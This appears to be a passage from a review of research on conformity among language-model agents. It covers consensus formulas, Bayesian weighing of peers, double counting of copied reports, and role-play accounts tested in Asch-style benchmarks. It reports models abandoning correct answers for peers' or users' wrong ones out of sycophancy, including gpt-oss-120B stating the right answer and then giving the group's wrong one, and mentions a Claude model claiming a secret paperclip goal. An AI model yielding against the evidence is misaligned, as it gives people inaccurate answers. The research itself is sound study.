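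Half the agents start with one option and half with another, such as the letters k and z. The program then picks one agent at random and shows it the current choices of all the others, each listed under a random name. The agent replies with the option it supports. It does not see its own current choice or any record of earlier turns. The program repeats this until all the agents agree or have had an average of ten turns each. Nobody tells the agents to agree, and neither option is better.

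With 50 agents, groups of Claude 3 Opus and groups of GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku and groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent chose an option when a given share of the group already held it. If the share is $x$, the option's lead is $m = 2x - 1$, which is 0 at an even split, 0.2 at 60 per cent and 1 when everyone holds it. The chance that the next agent chooses the option is approximately

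$$P = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, sets how steeply the chance rises with the lead. At $\beta = 0$ the agent tosses a coin, and at a very high $\beta$ it always joins the majority. The formula gives these chances, in per cent:

| Share that holds the option now (%) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
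|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| 75 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 |
| 90 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.2 |

A lead grows when the chance of choosing an option is higher than its current share. At $\beta = 2$, the next agent has a 69 per cent chance of choosing an option that 60 per cent of the group holds, so the option's share tends to rise. It levels off at about 98 per cent, where chance and share are equal. At $\beta = 0.5$, the chance is only 55 per cent, so the group drifts back toward an even split. The threshold is $\beta = 1$ because $\tanh(\beta m)$ is almost equal to $\beta m$ for small leads. Each new choice then reproduces, on average, $\beta$ times the current lead, so the lead shrinks when $\beta$ is less than one. Just above the threshold, the group settles into a lasting division. At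 $\beta = 1.2$, for example, about 83 per cent end up with one option and 17 per cent with the other.

Full consensus needs a steeper curve, and how steep depends on the size of the group. At $\beta = 2$, about 2 per cent of the agents hold the minority option at any time. In a group of 50 that is one agent, and before long there will by chance be none. In a group of 1,000 it is about 21 agents, who would all have to join the majority at once, which practically never happens. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that consensus comes quickly when $\beta$ exceeds roughly

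$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and ln the natural logarithm. The threshold is about 1.2 for 10 agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000.

The majority force of most models weakened as the group grew, so each model has a critical size beyond which consensus becomes very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree, so the researchers divided them by the option they held and started again with each part. The parts kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

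De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, since people in such groups know one another and the agents only read a list. The curve is not quite universal. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that every model followed the same law, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit it in the first version of De Marzo and colleagues' paper. Llama 3 70B's curve was also very different under two of five prompt wordings, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed.

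Weak models might have failed to agree because they could not tell which option was ahead. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by asking the models for the more frequent letter in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 80 per cent of nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore identify the majority but still not follow it. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the main prompt produces the effect. However, the two prompts also set different tasks, since one asks for the most frequent letter and the other for the option that the agent wants to support.

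When a question has a right answer, agents respond to correctness as well as to numbers. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions, and fitted a related model from physics. On mathematics questions, discussion improved the groups' accuracy, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, the groups often moved to the political right.

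### Consensus on the less preferred option

The letters k and z were chosen because models have strong preferences between meaningful words, such as favouring "yes" over "no". Two papers from 2026 found that a group whose members share a preference does not always settle on it.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each pick a word and receive a reward if the words match. The agents see only their own recent rounds, and nobody tells them that they belong to a group. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the study, some populations strengthened their members' preference, some developed a preference that the agents did not have individually, and others settled on the word that their members disfavoured.

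In the naming game, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew, for every model and pair of words, until it was practically certain. Depending on the model and words, this took from two to about ten thousand agents. This is compatible with the finding that large groups fail to agree, because an agent in the naming game reads a short history of its own encounters, which does not get longer as the population grows, and is rewarded for matching.

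De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, returned to the list of opinions and added preferences to the formula. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from "pizza" and "pasta" to "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", mostly with 50 agents. The chance of choosing the first opinion becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\},$$

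where $h$ is the model's bias. A positive $h$ works like an extra lead for the first opinion.

In a model with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, each agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion, which it prefers, 69 per cent of the time, so the group will almost certainly adopt it. If 90 per cent of the group starts with the second opinion, however, each agent chooses the first only 8.3 per cent of the time. That is less than the 10 per cent who already hold it, so its share falls further, and the group settles with about 94 per cent holding the opinion its members disfavour. In this example, the preferred opinion tends to lose if it starts with less than about 28 per cent of the group.

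A strong enough bias prevents this trap. With $h = 0.4$ and the same 90 per cent majority, an agent chooses the first opinion 16.8 per cent of the time, so its share grows from 10 per cent and the group returns to it. For $\beta = 2$, the trap disappears above a bias of about 0.27. The researchers used the general form of this boundary to sort pairs of opinions for each model. More than 60 per cent of the pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent could trap a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 per cent could trap GPT-5 mini. When they started groups on the disfavoured side, the boundary correctly predicted on which pairs the groups would stay there and on which they would recover.

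In one example, groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to gender self-identification. When 90 per cent of a group started with biological sex classification, virtually all runs ended there. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups chose renewable energy from every starting point.

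Agents that are present only temporarily can change a group's opinion permanently. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 such agents moved the group to the second opinion for good. On a pair that contrasted renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its earlier opinion even after 225 had been added and removed. The researchers report that for some pairs it is enough if fewer than 10 per cent of agents are stubborn, but in the gender example the 35 made up 41 per cent of everyone present.

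The paper calls the trapped groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite of what the same group would choose from an even start. That opinion need not be harmful or false, and some of the pairs are matters of taste. The bias $h$ comes from prompts that list other agents' opinions, so it measures what an agent prefers when the group is split, which may differ from what it would say if asked alone.

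### The shape of the network

In these simulations, every agent sees all the others. In most deployed systems, an agent sees only some of the others, so it can follow only the majority among those it sees. A minority that posts more often or is central in the network may look like a majority.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of seven agents that judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In some networks, information flowed to one central agent, which made the decision. In others, each agent exchanged judgments with two to six neighbours for up to ten rounds.

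Each agent gave a verdict $y$ (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. The researchers did not leave the revision entirely to the models. In most conditions a formula combined an agent's verdict with those of its neighbours (a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here):

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

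If the score $s_i$ is 0.5 or more, the agent's verdict becomes "false". The weight $\alpha$ sets how much its own view counts. In a comparison condition without the formula, the models simply read their neighbours' messages and decided for themselves. These are the results for GPT-4o, which was right on 70 per cent of the claims when it worked alone:

| Neighbours per agent | Accuracy, α = 0.75 (%) | Rounds to consensus | Accuracy, no formula (%) | Rounds to consensus |
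|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 5.1 | 71 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 82 | 4.7 | 73 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 83 | 4.1 | 74 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 84 | 3.5 | 75 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 85 | 3.4 | 76 | 5.0 |

More connections made the groups faster and, on average, more accurate. They also made the remaining errors worse, because densely connected groups more often agreed on a wrong verdict with high confidence.

The formula produces part of this effect because it adds up the neighbours' votes without averaging them, so an agent with more neighbours gives its own view less weight. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 0.75$ thinks a claim is true, all its neighbours think it false, and everyone is equally confident. With two neighbours its score is 0.40 and it keeps its verdict, but with six the score is 0.67 and it switches. The condition without the formula is therefore better evidence of how the models themselves behave, and there the gain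 from extra connections was still about five points.

In the centralised networks, the result depended mainly on the agent in the middle. With GPT-4o at the centre and GPT-3.5 on one of the two branches below it, the central agent was right 82 per cent of the time. With GPT-3.5 at the centre and GPT-4o on one of the branches, its accuracy fell to 77 per cent. The central agent also agreed more often with the branch that ran on its own model. In the first arrangement, it agreed with that branch 87 per cent of the time and with the other 74 per cent. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward similar reasoning. But two copies of one model often reach the same verdict without influencing each other, so the central agent would probably have agreed more with that branch even if it had ignored both.

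### Why the curve does not reveal a motive

Agreement among a thousand agents does not show that they want to agree. In the formula, consensus requires only that an agent be more likely to choose an option when more of the others hold it, and that this probability rise steeply enough. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet tend to line up with one another, though atoms have no desires.

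Agents could have the same majority force whether they copy because they treat the majority as evidence, follow a social script or have a social motive. If agents of each kind have a 69 per cent chance of picking an option that 60 per cent of their group holds, their groups will behave identically, and measuring the groups' speed, size or final opinion will not distinguish them. In De Marzo's experiments the agent does not know which option it held before, so it cannot experience the conflict between its own answer and the group's that troubled Asch's students.

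Experimenters can also write a reason to conform into the prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 per cent of the agents in each group had a private belief against a policy and a written goal to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Between 55 and 65 per cent conformed, whether the group had 10 agents or 40. Because the agents' instructions included fitting in, the result shows how well the models followed those instructions, not whether they would want to fit in without them.

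## First view: agents treat the majority as evidence

The simplest explanation of conformity is that other agents' answers are evidence about which answer is correct. If several agents have worked on a question and all answer B, B is more likely to be correct, and a model that switches from A to B is using that evidence sensibly. This is informational influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, and it requires no social script or social motive.

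This view also allows for mistakes. A model does not know that the researchers scripted its peers' wrong answers. Yielding to four agreeing peers could lead it to the right answer in most situations and still seem unreasonable in an experiment that includes only cases where the peers are wrong.

### How many peers should change an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the point at which yielding becomes the better bet. Suppose a question has two options and the model is 80 per cent sure of A, so that the odds are 4 to 1 for A. Its peers are right 60 per cent of the time. If B is correct, a peer says B 60 per cent of the time, and if A is correct, a peer says B by mistake 40 per cent of the time. Each peer who says B therefore multiplies the odds for B by 60/40, or 1.5. When the peers judge independently, these factors multiply:

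$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{1}{4} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

| Peers who say B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for B, against 4 for A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | 7.59 |
| Probability of B (%) | 20 | 27 | 36 | 46 | 56 | 65 |

A is still more probable than B with three peers, but not with four. A model that always gives its most probable answer would therefore switch to B at the fourth peer, although that peer moves the probability by only ten points. A model that began 90 per cent sure of A would switch at the sixth peer, and one that began 99 per cent sure would switch at the twelfth.

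If the four peers all copied their answer from one source, they count as one. The weight for B is then 1.5 against 4 for A, so A remains the better answer. Real groups of agents usually fall between these cases. According to *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), errors are correlated both among copies of one model and among models from the same provider, even when their designs differ. Four copies of one model therefore count as more than one independent opinion but fewer than four.

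### Less certain models yield more

On this view, a model should yield more often when it is less sure of its own answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found this in four families of small open-weight models that newer ones have since replaced (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2). Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the factual questions it got right. They then repeated each question in a dialogue where one to nine participants had already given the same wrong answer. When answering alone, a model had been more confident on the questions where it never gave in than on those where it gave in at least once.

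They also broke the results down by the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The tuned version of Llama 3 conformed most in the subjects where it was least accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity. When the other participants gave assorted wrong answers instead of the same one, the model's accuracy hardly fell, so the dialogue format itself did not cause the conformity.

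Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, repeated the experiment with 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. They used MMLU, a set of hard science questions (GPQA) and a set of short factual questions without answer options (SimpleQA). The figures are the percentage of correct answers that a model gave up for the peers' wrong one:

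| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |

Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92, stronger than in 2024. A model's parameter count did not predict its conformity. Some of the conformity came from lucky guesses, since a model that guessed correctly has little reason to defend its answer. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked only at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of these on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. This also fits the worked example, because four peers can outweigh a belief that one peer cannot.

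A small experiment with GPT-4o is weaker support than its results suggest. Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, chose three tasks that they ranked from most to least certain. The model judged the similarity of circles, identified brain tumours and assessed children's drawings for psychiatric signs. It answered alone, after five wrong peers, or after a mixture of right and wrong peers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

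| Peers | Circles | Brain tumours | Children's drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five, all wrong | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Some right, some wrong | 80 | 100 | 0 |

Shoval and colleagues ran only ten trials for each combination, so the difference between circles and tumours under full pressure is a single answer. With mixed peers, the order of those two tasks reverses. Accuracy fell sharply on the drawings, but GPT-4o answered all three tasks perfectly when alone, so its solo accuracy is no evidence that it was less certain about the drawings.

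Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured certainty directly in GPT-5.4 and six open-weight models. They put each multiple-choice question to a model 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is 0 when the model always picks the same option and 1 bit when it splits evenly between two. In a separate conversation, the model chose an answer and then read a suggestion of a new, wrong option. The table shows how often models switched to it:

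| Switched to the new option (%) | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models, always the same answer | 29.0 | 24.5 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| All seven models, varying answers | 39.6 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.4, always the same answer | 16.6 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4, varying answers | 18.1 | 16.3 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

Uncertainty raised the rate in every column, but models also switched when their answers had never varied. Guo and colleagues call this second kind of switching "pure sycophancy", meaning agreement to please the user, and compare it to normative influence. The measurement does not establish that motive, because a model that gives the same answer 100 times can still be wrong, so a new suggestion may still be worth considering. The pressure also came from a user, and post-training may teach a model to treat users differently from other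 agents.

### Before and after post-training

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reduced conformity in all four model families they tested. The reduction was large in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, the base version of Llama 3, which has had no post-training, agreed 63 per cent of the time and the tuned version 25 per cent. If conformity came mainly from training models to please raters, the base versions should have conformed less than the tuned ones.

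This counts against one social explanation, but it does not show that the base models were weighing evidence. A base model continues text, and after five lines that each end in "B", another "B" is likely. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea by replacing the separate lines with one sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, although the sentence contains the same evidence. An agent that only weighed evidence would have responded equally to both.

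*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the internal workings of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The parts of the network that carry a stated opinion into the answer already existed in the base model. Post-training strengthened them, more than doubling the effect of the ten strongest (from 0.051 to 0.116), but hardly changed the parts that retrieve the model's own answer. Zhu and colleagues' tuned models, by contrast, gave in less often. The two findings concern different models and measures, and they leave open how post-training changes conformity in the largest models, whose developers rarely release a base version.

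### How the weights compare with Bayes' rule

A stricter test is whether models give peers the right amount of weight. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often each source was right. Models almost always chose the option that the combined evidence favoured, and they were more confident when the evidence was stronger. The researchers then estimated a weight for each source, where 1 means the influence Bayes' rule prescribes. In the legal task, where every source was right 55 per cent of the time, advisers had a weight of 1.55 and the private clue 0.81. The researchers interpreted the extra weight on advisers as a sign of something like normative influence.

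Converting the weights back into reliabilities makes the effect look smaller:

| Task | Stated reliability (%) | Private clue, as weighted (%) | Advisers, as weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55 | 54 | 58 |
| Medical | 67 | 60 | 61 |
| Investment | 70 | 67 | 65 |

The models treated an adviser who was right 55 per cent of the time as if it were right 58 per cent of the time. They also underrated good advisers, so the weights they gave advice seem partly to reflect errors in estimating probabilities. They gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights, which is easier to explain if they responded to the information and not to its source.

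Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a larger departure from Bayes' rule. They measured how probable an open-weight model considered each possible answer to an arithmetic problem, then showed it an answer from a user or a tool such as a calculator. In their formula,

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = w \cdot \log(\text{initial odds}) + \text{evidence},$$

a Bayesian has $w = 1$. In nine models, $w$ lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave too little weight to what they had believed before. In the worked example, a weight of 0.4 would shrink the odds of 4 to 1 for A to about 1.7 to 1, and the second peer would tip the balance instead of the fourth. Such a model still responds to evidence, but it yields too early.

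A suggested answer persuaded these models more if they already found it plausible. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65 per cent of the time, but comparable wrong numbers 6 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule predicts such a difference, because a plausible answer starts with higher odds. It also predicts the contrast that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found between near and distant words.

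However, one result from the same study is hard to reconcile with careful weighing. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which every clause of a formula must be true. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 wrong solutions when it was asked to judge them and could write out its working, but it adopted every one when they appeared as suggestions while it was solving the puzzles. The other models adopted wrong solutions between 93 and 100 per cent of the time. The models may have done this partly because they did not check the suggestions. On the study's science problems, ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer before answering, out of 4,096 allowed. Gemma 4 31B adopted fewer wrong answers when it wrote more.

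*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yielded to a unanimous majority still represented their original premise in their internal activity, although nobody had stated it. This is a related possible difficulty for the view that the agents had changed their minds. But it does not show that they still believed their first answers, since a person who accepts that the others are probably right also remembers why she disagreed.

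### Copies that count as confirmation

The clearest way for an evidence-weigher to go wrong is to count one source several times, and some models do. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false claims about invented people, backed by one news report or by three identical reprints from different outlets. In a third version, a note explained that all the reprints came from one wire story. The percentages of false claims that the models accepted were:

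| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmations and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of a story provide the same evidence as one, so its acceptance should have returned to about 64 per cent. Instead it fell to zero, probably because the model took the note as a warning. On medical questions, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to several reports of the same trial even when they could recognise the shared source. In a simulation in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), the calibration of a method that assumed independence worsened rapidly as reports from a single source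 multiplied.

Some recent models do much better when the prompt describes the dependence exactly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, three from each. Every report was right 65 per cent of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly the errors within a source were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the Bayesian probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to sources whose three reports agreed:

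| Correlation within a source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Worth implied by Haiku 5.5's answers | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol had reasoning switched on and the two smaller models did not, so size alone may not explain the difference. Telling Opus and Sol to count each source only once made them less accurate when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence.

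The objection that models ignore independence is therefore true of only some models. It also matters less in a typical conformity experiment, where the prompt lists several participants without indicating whether they copied one another. Assuming that their answers are independent is then reasonable, though often wrong when the participants are copies of the same model.

### Allies, and questions without a right answer

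Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally does not always reduce conformity, which is consistent with the evidence view. In the worked example, when four peers choose B, one ally for A lowers the weight for B from 5.06 to 3.38, and the model returns to A. When seven peers choose B, one ally lowers the weight only from 17.1 to 11.4, which is still more than enough for the model to choose B. An ally who *increases* conformity is harder to explain, unless the model has reason to think that peer is usually wrong.

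Conformity on matters of taste is a more serious objection, since no evidence can show that bananas are the correct fruit to prefer. One reply is that other people's choices are evidence of something else, such as what would suit the meeting or what the person who wrote the prompt wants. This reply preserves the view but blurs the line between it and normative influence, because evidence about what others expect is close to what Deutsch and Gerard meant by that term. It also doesn't explain why a named ballot produces more conformity than an anonymous one, as Bito and colleagues report, since the other votes are the same in both.

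The agents in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* pose a similar problem because they publicly supported a policy they privately opposed. An agent persuaded by the group's evidence should change its private belief as well as its public statement. When the researchers removed both the goal of fitting in and the statement about the group's opinion from the prompt, between 52 and 92 per cent still conformed, depending on the model. The agents did, however, take public statements as evidence of what the others believed. When asked privately what share of the group opposed the policy, they gave figures 14 to 38 percentage points below the true 80 per cent.

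### Predictions that separate this view from the others

If agents treat the majority as evidence, the reliability of the peers should determine how the majority affects them. Peers who guess at random should have no effect, however many there are. On a question with two options, peers who are right only 40 per cent of the time should push a model *away* from their answer, since each one multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 40/60. Neither a script of giving in to the group nor a wish to belong predicts this reversal. BenchForm's Doubt condition comes closest to testing it. Models in that condition often abandoned a right answer when peers with a bad record gave it, but they had to work out for themselves that these peers were unreliable.

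Changes that don't affect the evidence should make no difference. A model should answer the same way whether or not the peers will see its answer, whether or not they belong to its team, and whether or not it will meet them again. It should count copies only once if it knows they are copies.

The view also predicts that a model will follow a correct majority for the same reasons that it follows a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo found that prompts which made models resist wrong peers also made them reject correct ones. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect on its answer, preserved 7.9 percentage points more correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer useful corrections. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and only in subjects where the models could usually work out the answer themselves. Unlike a prompt that merely favours the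 model's own answer, a sound derivation adds evidence.

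## Second view: agents act out social scripts learned from human text

A model could also conform by continuing a familiar story in which a character goes along with the group, without treating the group's answer as evidence. This would not require low confidence in its own answer or anything that works like a wish to please the others.

### Conformity as a role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the behaviour of chatbots as role-play. A chatbot's developer puts a short description of a character, such as a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, and some sample lines before the user's words. The model then writes what such a character would probably say next. The training text supplies "a vast repertoire of archetypes" from novels, biographies, interviews and news reports. The chatbot can therefore play a rejected lover if the conversation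 drifts toward a love triangle, or the rogue computer of science fiction if the conversation is about shutting it down. On this account, the model is continuing a familiar kind of story in both cases, and the chatbot does not want anything.

They use the game of Twenty Questions to illustrate how loosely a model holds a role. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object hasn't picked one. It only makes each answer fit its earlier answers. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits those answers.

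An Asch trial could work the same way, with each new run continuing the story in one plausible way. If participant 8 gives in to the group in 35 of 100 runs, that rate measures how likely this ending is after that prompt, not the strength of any desire to fit in.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models without post-training, and were unsure how well their account would fit models with it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, extend that account to current assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their version, a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. As evidence they cite behaviour that looks borrowed from stories. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and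 a red tie. When researchers started another Claude model's reply with words about a secret goal, it said the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If descriptions of people in psychology textbooks have the same effect, repeated statements that Asch's subjects went along with the group might be enough to make a model do the same when a prompt puts it in their place, even if it has never seen transcripts of his sessions.

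The same account also predicts independence. The Assistant is a helpful, knowledgeable character, and such a character would name the right line. The model should yield only when the prompt moves it away from that character or changes what a helpful character would do.

### Three versions of the view

"The model acts out a script" can mean at least three things. The model may recognise Asch's experiment and recall the outcome that published accounts report. It may follow a general script for how people in groups usually behave, learned from fiction, forum threads and descriptions of meetings as much as from psychology. Or it may follow instructions, doing what the wording of the prompt implies it should do.

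The three predict different results when an experimenter changes the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Recall | General group script | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented task replaces Asch's lines | Conformity falls sharply | Conformity stays | Conformity stays |
| The group stays, but nothing points to a known experiment | Conformity falls | Conformity stays | Conformity falls if the removed words carried the hint |
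| The prompt gives the experiment a wrong name | The model follows whichever experiment it recognises | Conformity stays | The model does what the wrong name suggests |

Instruction-following is the easiest to demonstrate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a repeat of a simulation in which agents spread fake news. The original prompt told the agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. With that line, about 56 per cent of the agents ended up believing the false story, and without it about 33 per cent did. Agents also copied the instruction word for word into their reasoning. The spread of belief in the original simulation was presented as emerging from the group, but much of it came from that line in the prompt.

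### Naming the experiment, changing the task and adding a personality

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built a benchmark called PsyAgentBench to separate these possibilities. In its version of Asch's experiment, five scripted confederates write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the subject model gives its own. Bose varied three things and ran every combination of them:

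- The system prompt, which sets up the model before the conversation starts, either said that the model was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or described an ordinary group task.
- The task was either Asch's line judgment or an invented equivalent, in which the model matched strings of symbols.
- The prompt gave the model no personality, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one ("skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others").

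Three open-weight models took the test, two from Meta's Llama family and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. Without a personality, they gave the group's wrong answer on this percentage of 120 critical trials:

| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

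Naming the experiment made no difference to the Llama models, but it took gpt-oss-120B from never conforming to conforming on five out of every six trials. Because there were few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76 to 89 per cent, which is still far above zero.

Asch's students erred on 36.8 per cent of critical trials. The model gpt-oss-120B conformed more than twice as often, so it was not reproducing the published figure. A model might exaggerate in this way if it had learned the experiment from one-sided textbook accounts, or if it took the word "conformity" in its prompt as a request to conform.

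When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. In one response it wrote that it was following the group's consensus even though the correct line was 15 units long. Asch would have called this yielding at the level of action, since the model gave no sign that its judgment had changed. A model that weighed its peers' answers as evidence would have concluded that they were probably right, so these trials fit the view that it was following a social script much better. Bose cautions that the model's explanation is also generated text and may not reveal what caused the answer.

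The effect of the name fell from 83.3 to 39.2 per cent in the invented task. Some of the conformity therefore depended on Asch's lines, as we would expect if the models were recalling his experiment, but much of it carried over to symbols that no account of the experiment mentions.

The agreeable personality changed the picture for the Llama models as well. With the experiment named and that sentence in the prompt, the rates were as follows:

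| Model | Lines (%) | Invented symbols (%) | Share of the effect that remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2 | 3.8 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7 | 85.8 | 89 |

Llama 3.3 70B gives the strongest evidence for recall. The name, the personality and the five wrong peers were the same in both columns. Only the material changed, from lines to symbols, and nearly all the conformity disappeared. If the model had been following a general group script, or obeying the sentence about group harmony, which was in both prompts, it should have conformed with symbols too. But recall alone cannot explain the result, because the name without the personality had produced almost no conformity. Conformity apparently required both a familiar experiment and a character who would plausibly give in.

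Difficulty does not easily explain the drop. Working alone, the Llama models made mistakes on up to 10 per cent of the symbol tasks, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none. Models usually follow their peers more on tasks they find harder, so the difficulty should have raised the Llama models' conformity. Still, the difference in ability complicates the table's comparison between the models.

gpt-oss-120B still conformed on the new material, which suggests a general script or instruction-following rather than recall. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because a prompt that says the model "values group harmony highly" is almost an instruction to conform. The disagreeable personality eliminated conformity in all three models, but its wording ("comfortable disagreeing with others") describes the outcome just as directly. Bose therefore treats both sentences as instructions and makes no claim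 about personality traits. The planned follow-up would describe the characters through their behaviour, without words that overlap with the result.

### What happened with four other famous experiments

PsyAgentBench also includes four other classic effects, which Bose tested only on gpt-oss-120B. They help because a model that simply acts out whatever famous result the prompt mentions should act out all of them. Three of them produce a number that is easy to compare:

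- Anchoring is the pull of a suggested number on a person's estimate.
- Framing makes people prefer a sure outcome when the prompt speaks of gains and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses.
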